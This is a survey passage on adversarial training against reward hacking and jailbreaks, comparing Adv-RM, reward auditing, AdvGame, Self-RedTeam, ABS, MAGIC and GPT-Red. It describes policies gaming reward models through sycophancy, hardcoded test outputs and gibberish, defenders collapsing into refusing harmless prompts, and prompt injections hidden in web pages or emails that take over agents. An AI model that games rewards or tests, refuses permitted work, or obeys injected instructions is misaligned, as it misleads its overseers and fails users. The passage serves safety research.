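Asking people to check every suspicious response, as the 2016 proposal implied, would be expensive. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replace most of that checking with a second reward model. In their method, Adv-RM, R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ gives a second opinion. Both have scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker, itself a language model, learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that maximize

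E[R₁(x, y) − w·R₂(x, y)] subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x),

where T(x) is the average R₁ score of an ordinary model's responses to the prompt x. The weight w is between 8 and 12. No multiplier enforces the constraint. A response that misses the threshold simply gets R₁ minus a constant of 25, which is normally far less than it would get for a successful attack.

The large weight matters because two reward models can score a good response differently. Suppose R₁ and R₂ score one response 5 and 3, and another 1 and −1. The difference is 2 for both, although both models rate the first as good. With w = 10, the attacker gets −25 for the first and 11 for the second, so it learns to write responses that R₂ rates as bad.

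A filter then keeps only responses for which R₁ exceeds T(x) and R₁ − wR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the ordinary model's responses. If those values follow a bell curve, only about one ordinary response in 40 would meet the second condition.

Each response that passes becomes the rejected half of a new comparison. The preferred half is an ordinary response with an above-average R₁ score. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack again.

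The method assumes that a response is bad when reward models strongly disagree about it. To test this, Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and trained two smaller reward models on its preferences. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's responses. Part of this difference may come from the wider range of disagreement among the attacker's responses, since a wider range tends to strengthen a correlation. Still, the result supports using disagreement to find extreme cases rather than to adjust the reward of every response, as pessimistic ensembles do.

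### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people judged 50 pairs of responses per method without knowing which method had produced which response. Two language models judged the responses to 128 prompts. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response higher but the judge chose the other one. The table gives success rates in percent. "Over-optimization" means training a policy on the reward model for three times the best number of steps and using its responses.

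| Reward model | Over-optimization, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24 | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 18 | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron favored long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B favored text without punctuation. Attacks transferred only weakly to or from Skywork, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. The low figure from Llama 405B may mean the attacks also worked on the judge.

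In the synthetic setting, where the large reward model supplied the correct scores, Bukharin and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The full attack succeeded 93% of the time under a strict criterion. The rate was 73% without the filter and 16% with equal weights on the two reward models. It fell to zero without the threshold on R₁, presumably because the attacker could earn a high reward with responses that both models scored low.

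### Retraining in rounds

Policies trained on the corrected reward model kept improving over the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Their peak quality rose only slightly in the synthetic test, so the main benefit was that reward hacking began later. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, which suggests that a standard accuracy test is a poor measure of how well a reward model withstands optimization.

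After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded, which means that one kind of attacker, guided by one kind of second opinion, could find no more flaws. A different attacker might still succeed.

Policies did best with about 1,000 adversarial examples, and adding more made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the attacker's responses because they are too similar. Once an attacker can reliably exploit one flaw, training gives it little incentive to find others.

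Ordinary RLHF took 224 hours of processor time in these experiments, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model. Two rounds bring the total to 672 hours, three times as much as ordinary RLHF.

### Mistakes that both reward models share

Adv-RM can't find a flaw that R₁ and R₂ share, and its objective steers the attacker away from such flaws. Suppose both reward models overrate flattery and score a flattering but wrong answer at 2. With w = 10, the attacker gets 2 − 20 = −18 and learns to avoid flattery. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses responses that all the reward models overrate. Amodei and colleagues had given the same warning about combining several reward functions, since some bad behavior may affect all of them.

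*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Adv-RM on flaws of this type and compared it with the paper's own method, in which a "hacker" model looks for exploits and an "auditor" learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal activations. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. A sycophantic answer abandons a correct position because the user disagrees, and a gamed coding task is one where the model cheats the tests, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs.

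| Training | Sycophantic answers | Gamed coding tasks | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Adv-RM removed more than half of the increase in sycophancy that PPO had caused, but it did only slightly better than averaging reward models, which needs no attacker. Beigi and colleagues blame the small margin on biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models picked up from the same training data. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment didn't measure whether the two models agreed on the sycophantic answers. Retraining on the hacker's responses worked better than Adv-RM, so part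 of the difference comes from how the attacker searches.

The auditor doesn't need a second reward model. It learns from responses that people preferred and from hacker responses that outscore them but shift the activations in a different direction from the one separating preferred and rejected responses. After the game, the auditor stays frozen while a new policy trains on the reward R·A^γ, where A is the estimated probability that a response is genuine and γ sets the strictness. The formula suits positive scores, but if R is −2, a low A moves the reward up toward zero, so flagging a response raises its reward.

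### Fixed attacks in place of a trained attacker

Developers can also train a reward model against fixed recipes for altering text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, apply the same recipes to reward models and to two kinds of search model, retrievers and rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a query. Damaging a text should not raise its score under any of these models. Training alters each text in a single step and adds a penalty whenever the altered version scores higher than the original.

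The recipes include making simple edits to characters and words, swapping words using the model's gradients, and inserting an unrelated sentence. Another method shifts the numbers that represent the words inside the network. The table shows the percentage of attacks on the reward models that succeeded. "Plausible swaps" replace words with others that are likely in context according to a language model, and no training method used them.

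| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Shifted representations | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
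| All four | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Protection against one attack carried over only partly to others. For rerankers, training against inserted sentences made word-swap attacks slightly easier. Combining the methods gave the broadest protection with little loss of accuracy. Plausible swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, but they took an average of 83 steps instead of 49.

Word swaps had looked much weaker in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, where human judges counted at most 20% of them as successful. The search effort probably explains much of the difference. Bukharin and colleagues generated no more than 100 variants per response. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidates each, or about 131,000 variants, and started from responses that people had already rejected. A claim that a reward model resists attack is therefore hard to interpret without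 knowing how many variants the attacker could try. Reinforcement learning can try many, since the policy samples responses throughout training.

Tamber and colleagues then used the reward models for RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With a KL penalty of 0.02, a language model acting as judge preferred the policy from the combined training in 46.1% of cases and the policy from the ordinary reward model in 39.9%. With a weaker penalty of 0.01, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The policy from the combined training also drifted less from its starting point, which is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A more strongly trained reward model predicted human preferences worse than the ordinary one, but its policies did about as well as those from the milder version.

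### A discriminator that keeps learning

Adv-RM trains one player while the other stays frozen, so each stage is an ordinary training problem and the players can't cycle within it. They could still cycle from round to round if old flaws returned in each new reward model, but Adv-RM keeps all earlier adversarial examples in the training data. However, the last reward model is frozen while the final policy trains on it, so nothing corrects a flaw that this policy finds.

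Simultaneous play closes that gap but brings back the problem of two learners that each keep adjusting to the other. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a model that plays chords along with a live melody. Learned reward models score how well the chords fit the melody. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploits them by repeating a few safe chords, which score well but bore the musicians.

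Wu and colleagues add a discriminator that receives only the chords and outputs D, the estimated probability that they come from human-written music. The policy earns an extra reward of

−log(1 − D),

and the discriminator trains on the policy's latest output. Repetitive chords are easy to tell from real ones, so they earn little of this reward.

The discriminator must not learn too fast. If it gives two chord sequences values of 0.4 and 0.5, their rewards are 0.51 and 0.69, a large enough difference for the policy to learn to favor the second. If a much stronger discriminator gives them 0.001 and 0.002, the rewards are about 0.001 and 0.002. The second sequence is still rated more realistic, but the difference is too small to detect among the noise in the other rewards. Every discriminator update also changes the reward for the same chords, so the network that predicts future rewards has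 to relearn them.

A discriminator that learns too slowly causes the opposite problem. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one discriminator update per policy step can leave the discriminator undertrained and its reward noisy enough for the policy to hack. The paper's remedies are to update the discriminator several times per step, store old examples and cap the reward for each token.

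Wu and colleagues match the learning speeds of the policy and the discriminator by limiting when the discriminator learns. For the first 200 policy updates, it learns once every five updates. After that, it learns only when its reward to the policy has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three updates. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to a discriminator output of D ≈ 0.63. Even perfect imitation would earn only 0.69 against the best possible discriminator, which would output 0.5, so the average exceeds 1.0 only when the policy has clearly overtaken the discriminator. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator learned 40 times during the first 200 and 27 times during the remaining 800.

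The table shows results on melodies from the test set and from a collection not used in training. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

| System | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
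| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human-written chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

Diversity was still higher when averaged over three runs, at 25.5 compared with 20.9. The gain in harmony on the test set is less certain because it was about as large as the standard deviation between runs. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6.

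Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it significantly higher than an earlier reinforcement learning model for speed of adaptation and for their sense of control. But the earlier model had less training data and no entropy bonus, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

Wu and colleagues credit the gate with reducing oscillation, but they report no run without it. Gated training worked in their experiments, but they don't show that training would have failed without the gate. Beigi and colleagues adopted nearly the same gate for their auditor and added two safeguards. A stored set of old exploits keeps the auditor from forgetting them, and the hacker trains against a moving average of the auditor, which shifts only 0.5% of the way toward the current auditor at each update.

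A discriminator measures resemblance to existing data, which is different from quality. Doubling its weight in the reward lowered harmony on the test set from 0.497 to 0.456, as the policy responded less to the melody. When Wu and colleagues removed a set of hand-written rules, the policy produced invalid chord sequences despite the discriminator. For a chatbot, this kind of reward would discourage gibberish, but also answers better than any in the data.

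### Corrupted reasoning steps

Errors in mathematical steps can often be checked, so the adversary can have a clearer target. A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train such a model against a generator that rewrites correct steps to make them wrong. Each player's score depends on whether the new step is wrong and whether the reward model accepts it.

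| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's payoff | Reward model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The payoffs don't add up to a constant, so the game isn't zero-sum. They also allow a useless outcome in which the generator makes only errors and the reward model rejects everything. The generator always gets a higher payoff for an incorrect step than for a correct one, and if every step is incorrect, a reward model that rejects them all is always right. Training avoids this because half of the reward model's examples are correct steps from reference solutions. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator.

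A program decides whether a step is really wrong by comparing it with the reference step. It checks that the new step is similar in length and wording, then looks for differences in the algebra, numbers or units. This saves human labeling, but both players are trained on any mistakes the program makes.

Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, assuming that the number of possible steps is finite and that payoffs change continuously with the players' probabilities. They add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to each player's payoff and conclude that optimistic updates converge to a unique equilibrium at a linear rate. That conclusion depends on strong monotonicity, which roughly means that the players' combined updates always pull them toward the solution. The added terms make each player's payoff strongly concave in that player's own policy, and they infer strong monotonicity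 from this.

This inference fails for games that aren't zero-sum. Suppose two players choose x and y, with payoffs xy − 0.005x² and xy − 0.005y². Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own number, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. But starting from x = y = 1, gradient steps increase both numbers forever, because each player gains from the other's increase. The penalty must outweigh this interaction, and the weights in the experiments were only 0.01.

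The theorem also concerns probabilities, not network weights, and Juneja and colleagues state in a footnote that they don't claim to have found the equilibrium. In practice, they train one player for five gradient steps while keeping the other frozen, then switch.

The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. Juneja and colleagues used the reward model to guide four language models through math problems, sampling up to five versions of each step. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the four models, for the method and for ReST-MCTS, the strongest process reward model trained without an adversary.

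| Benchmark | ReST-MCTS | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (like the training data) | 89.3 | 88.5 | −0.9 |
| JEEBench | 64.6 | 67.7 | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4 | 78.6 | +5.2 |
| AIME25 | 83.9 | 86.4 | +2.6 |
| AMC | 53.7 | 55.3 | +1.6 |

The average gain in these results is 2.3 points, less than the 3.4 that Juneja and colleagues report. All of the gain comes from problems unlike the training data, where new kinds of error should matter most. The reward model also worked better as a training signal. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 86.8% of MATH500, compared with 83.0% for ReST-MCTS and 80.0% for a reward based only on final answers.

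Both stabilizers seem to matter. With one of the guided models, accuracy on MATH500 was 91.0% for the full method, 86.4% without the entropy bonus, 84.6% without optimistic updates and 83.6% without either. These figures measure the finished reward model, so they don't show whether the players oscillated.

Juneja and colleagues also adapted Adv-RM to reasoning steps. When guiding GPT-OSS-120B, it averaged 76.1% across the five benchmarks, compared with 83.3% for their method. The two methods used different training data and different ways of deciding which steps were wrong, so this isn't a clean comparison of play in rounds with near-simultaneous play.

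The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. In a problem about a die, it miscounted the odd faces early on. By step 3,000, it calculated every probability plausibly but took a plain average where the problem required a weighted one. The reward model still missed some misused theorems. For example, it accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator has trouble producing such errors. Enlarging the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters improved the results more than enlarging the reward model did, perhaps because a stronger generator makes a wider range of mistakes.

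## An attacker model and a defender model trained together

Like Safe RLHF, most training against jailbreaks proceeds in rounds. Developers collect successful attacks, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat. The defense lags because the collected attacks exploit the old model's weaknesses and may reveal little about the new one's. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) adds that these datasets are small, so models quickly overfit to their attack patterns.

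Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared training one side with training both in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When both sides learned, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. Defenders trained on fixed attacks soon resisted almost all of them. But a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way still gave harmful responses to 51.4% of the disguised harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark, compared with 27.2% when the attacker kept learning.

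In these games the adversary writes the prompts. Zheng, Guo and colleagues also proposed a game between an adversarial agent and a defensive agent in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*. Later designs differ mainly in how each player is rewarded and whether the two share a network.

### Separate goals for two models

Paulus and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train two separate language models with a method called AdvGame. Each round starts with a seed s, a plain request that is either harmful or harmless. The attacker, with policy ρ, rewrites it as a prompt x. The defender, with policy π, receives only x and writes a response y, so it has to infer whether the request is harmful. The objectives are

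defender: maximize E[R_def(s, x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

attacker: maximize E[R_att(s, x, y)] − β·KL(ρ‖ρ_ref).

AdvGame sets the attacker's reward by swapping the defender's goals. The attacker gains when the defender helps with a harmful seed or refuses a harmless one, but not when it writes gibberish. In a zero-sum game, R_att would equal −R_def, and the attacker would gain from anything that spoils the response. A prompt that makes the defender write gibberish would then count as a success, although it exposes no safety problem.

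A judge model compares outcomes in pairs instead of giving each one a score. For the defender, it compares two responses to the same prompt. For the attacker, it compares two prompts together with the responses they drew. Training then applies the DPO loss. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other, the defender minimizes

−log σ(β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

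The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of responses. This loss only approximates the attacker's objective, because it depends on how often an attack wins comparisons, while the objective depends on the attack's average reward. Suppose one attack always earns 1, while another earns 10 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise. The second has three times the average reward but loses 70% of comparisons with the first.

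To keep training stable, Paulus and colleagues generate prompts and responses with moving averages of the two models. At a decay rate of 0.95, the newest weights make up 5% of the average, so a sudden change in one model reaches the other gradually. They tested each part of the design on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded on three benchmarks, and a general usefulness score from Arena-Hard.

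| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores responses singly | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

Removing the moving average did the most damage, and freezing the attacker's skill did the least. Much of AdvGame's advantage therefore comes from stable training and a better signal from the judge, not from an adaptive attacker. Single scores produced better-looking rewards on validation prompts than comparisons did, but worse benchmark results. This pattern fits reward hacking, although the two reward curves came from different judges and aren't directly comparable. A version trained directly on numerical rewards with the GRPO algorithm had erratic learning curves and did worse on all three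 safety benchmarks. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning or reward design might fix this.

### AdvGame's safety and usefulness

The main baseline is Self-RedTeam, a method from Liu and colleagues in which one model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. Lower numbers are better in the first four rows of the table, and higher numbers are better in the rest. The compliance rows give the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

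| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN attacks | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest attacks | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| WildJailbreak compliance | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
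| XSTest compliance | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

For Qwen, AdvGame made attacks much less successful with little loss of usefulness. Llama's results are mixed. DAN attacks still succeeded 42% of the time, and the model refused about 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, so some of its safety probably comes from refusing too much.

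Self-RedTeam may also be able to do better than the Llama baseline suggests. Paulus and colleagues trained that baseline themselves with the public code. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama still complied with 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts after Self-RedTeam training.

### One model on both sides

In Self-RedTeam, the same network writes the attack and then answers it, with different instructions for each role. It reasons before each move, but the other role receives only the final text. A judge model, WildGuard-7B, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

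The defender's reward has one part for harmlessness and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is either +1 or −1, refusing a harmful prompt earns 2, and so does answering a harmless one. Refusing a harmless prompt earns 0, and giving harmful help with a harmful prompt earns −2. The attacker gets the negative of this sum, plus a bonus for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. Half the seeds are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything loses reward.

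With Qwen2.5-14B, the full method cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 74.2% to 37.2% and of HarmBench attacks from 13.1% to 6.4%. XSTest compliance stayed at about 96%. The full method includes extra supervised training on the original model's answers, which made the model more helpful but somewhat less safe. Without this training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 27.2% of the time, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%.

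### Why refusing everything can be an equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. They assume that a refusal always earns zero reward, so the defender can guarantee itself at least zero. If some prompt gave the defender a negative expected reward, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

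La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that this result allows a useless defender. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.
2. An unsafe response earns the defender −1, and a safe one earns at least 0.
3. A refusal earns 0 on every prompt.
4. On malicious prompts, no response earns more than 0.
5. If the attacker sends only malicious prompts, the defender can't improve on refusing them all.
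6. If the defender always refuses, every prompt gives the attacker 0, so the attacker can't improve either.

Always refusing is therefore an equilibrium. An ideal defender, which refuses malicious prompts and helps with all others, also earns 0 against this attacker, so the payoffs don't favor it over one that always refuses.

The argument is valid for the game in the theorem, but Self-RedTeam's actual rewards violate the third premise. Against a defender that always refuses, the attacker does best by sending harmless prompts, because the defender then earns only 0 instead of 2. The defender can then earn 2 by answering, so always refusing is no longer an equilibrium. But these rewards also weaken the safety theorem. With equal weights, a harmful response to a prompt that the judge labels harmless earns −1 + 1 = 0, so a nonnegative reward no longer guarantees that a response is safe.

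Refusal collapse happens in practice. Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, a different defense that disturbs a model's internal activations during training. This defense cut Llama's XSTest compliance from 92.4% to 0.4%.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, instead propose maximizing the defender's helpfulness on the harmless case where it is least helpful, subject to the constraint that it never fails on malicious cases. Always refusing meets this constraint but has the lowest possible helpfulness, so any useful defender without failures scores higher. A Lagrange multiplier would be awkward here because, as in RePO, no policy can stay strictly below the limit.

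### One network pulled two ways

La Malfa and colleagues also argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that sharing a network weakens the attacks:

1. Both roles use the same weights θ.
2. Each update adds the two roles' gradients, giving E[r·(∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(x))], where r is the defender's reward.
3. When a defense succeeds, r is positive, so the update makes the safe response more likely and the failed attack less likely.
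4. When an attack succeeds, the update makes that attack more likely while suppressing the response that let it succeed.
5. Because the weights are shared, a defender step of size η also changes the attacker's expected reward, by about η times the inner product of the two roles' gradients.

They conclude that the gradients conflict and the model settles into "self-consistency", where it writes attacks it can already handle, which put little pressure on the defender.

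The third and fourth steps would also hold for two separate models, since any attacker should drop attacks that fail and repeat those that work. The case for collapse therefore rests on the fifth step, but that step doesn't establish that the interference is large or even harmful. The analysis also leaves out the instructions that tell the network which role it is playing, and a large network may use them to keep the roles separate. So the argument shows only that sharing weights can weaken the attacker.

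Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights for each role. Against the original Qwen2.5 models, ABS attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. The defenders' results depended on model size. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

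| Qwen2.5 size | Benchmark | Original | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| 3B | HarmBench | 24.1 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| 7B | HarmBench | 23.4 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| 14B | HarmBench | 11.9 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

Self-RedTeam improved on the original models at every size, which should not have happened if sharing weights had removed the pressure on the defender. The results fit partial interference better than complete collapse. ABS also changes far fewer weights than full training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the roles. Some ABS runs also collapsed into producing strings of exclamation marks.

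AdvGame and ABS avoid the shared-weight problem by giving the attacker and defender separate weights. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) uses one model for both roles, so it remains exposed to that problem. Separate weights don't prevent the defender from always refusing, however. Preventing that depends on rewarding helpful answers to harmless prompts.

### What a learning attacker adds

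*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models, but alternates between them, freezing one while the other trains. It first teaches the attacker to disguise requests, since an ordinary chatbot often refuses to write attacks. As in Self-RedTeam, the defender loses reward for refusing harmless requests. The table shows test results on Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Training | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | WildJailbreak compliance | XSTest compliance |
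|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Prepared attacker, then frozen | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Unprepared attacker | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| Full method | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

The full method let through more attacks than any of the simpler versions, but it had the advantage of still answering nearly all the harmless prompts. A plausible reason is that a skilled attacker is also good at making harmless requests look suspicious, so the defender has to learn to tell them from real attacks instead of refusing both.

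An attacker can also become too specialized. GPT-Red, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues built at OpenAI, mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages, emails or files to take over an AI agent that reads them. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Training against many defenders gave it an incentive to probe each one for its own weaknesses. For prompt injections, the defenders earned reward by both resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they could not succeed by simply stopping work.

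The final training run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a test modeled on a public contest, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. GPT-Red had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5, so this last stage resembles the older sequence with a far stronger source of attacks. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

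### Safe against which attacks, and by whose judgment

Even at a true equilibrium, Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the expected reward is nonnegative on every prompt, not that every response is safe. On a prompt that the attacker never uses, a defender could give a safe answer worth 0.5 in 80% of cases and a harmful one worth −1 in the rest, for an average of 0.2. Wen and colleagues rule this out with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They acknowledge that finding such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, so their training only approximates it.

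The theorem also lets the attacker choose any prompt, while a trained attacker can use only those it finds. AdvGame's KL penalty narrows the search further. Under the best policy for such a penalty, with AdvGame's β of 0.1, an attack whose reward is 1 higher than usual becomes only about 22,000 times as likely as under the starting model. If the starting model would write it once in a trillion attempts, the trained attacker would write it about once in 45 million. Training lasts at most 1,000 steps with batches of 32, so the defender would almost certainly never face that attack.

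Paulus and colleagues' tests show such a gap. Two automated methods that write readable attacks succeeded against the AdvGame version of Qwen on 7.2% and 10.0% of HarmBench's requests. GCG, which searches for strings that people can't read, succeeded on 25.3%, slightly more than its 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues deliberately excluded such strings from their method's scope. AdvGame's own attacker, given ten tries per request, succeeded on 11.3%, so the defender was not safe even against the attacker it trained with.

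A response also counts as safe only if the judge rates it safe. If the judge misses a kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for producing it. If the judge wrongly flags harmless responses, the attacker can get rewarded for eliciting them, which teaches the defender to avoid harmless content. Liu and colleagues checked for such effects by testing Self-RedTeam with judges not used in its training, and attacks still succeeded less often than against the original models. This makes overfitting to one judge an unlikely explanation for the gains, but the test can't reveal errors that all the judges share. Wen and colleagues used the same judge, Qwen3Guard, for training and for their main safety tests, so overfitting is a greater concern for those results, though a separate test with GPT-4o as judge also showed improvement.

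*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues) trains the evaluator along with the attacker and defender. This could correct some of the evaluator's mistakes, but it also means that the standard for a safe response changes during training.

A judge that checks one exchange at a time can also miss harm spread over a conversation, when each answer is harmless alone but the answers together are not. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender limited to a fixed number of recent prompts cannot, in general, prevent all such attacks and still be helpful. The defender needs a running record of any earlier information that bears on safety, and in the worst case the number of situations this record must distinguish grows exponentially. Multi-turn attacks remain a weakness in practice. When Wen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with ten multi-turn strategies per harmful request,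 at least one succeeded for 94.9% of requests before MAGIC training and for 85.4% afterward.
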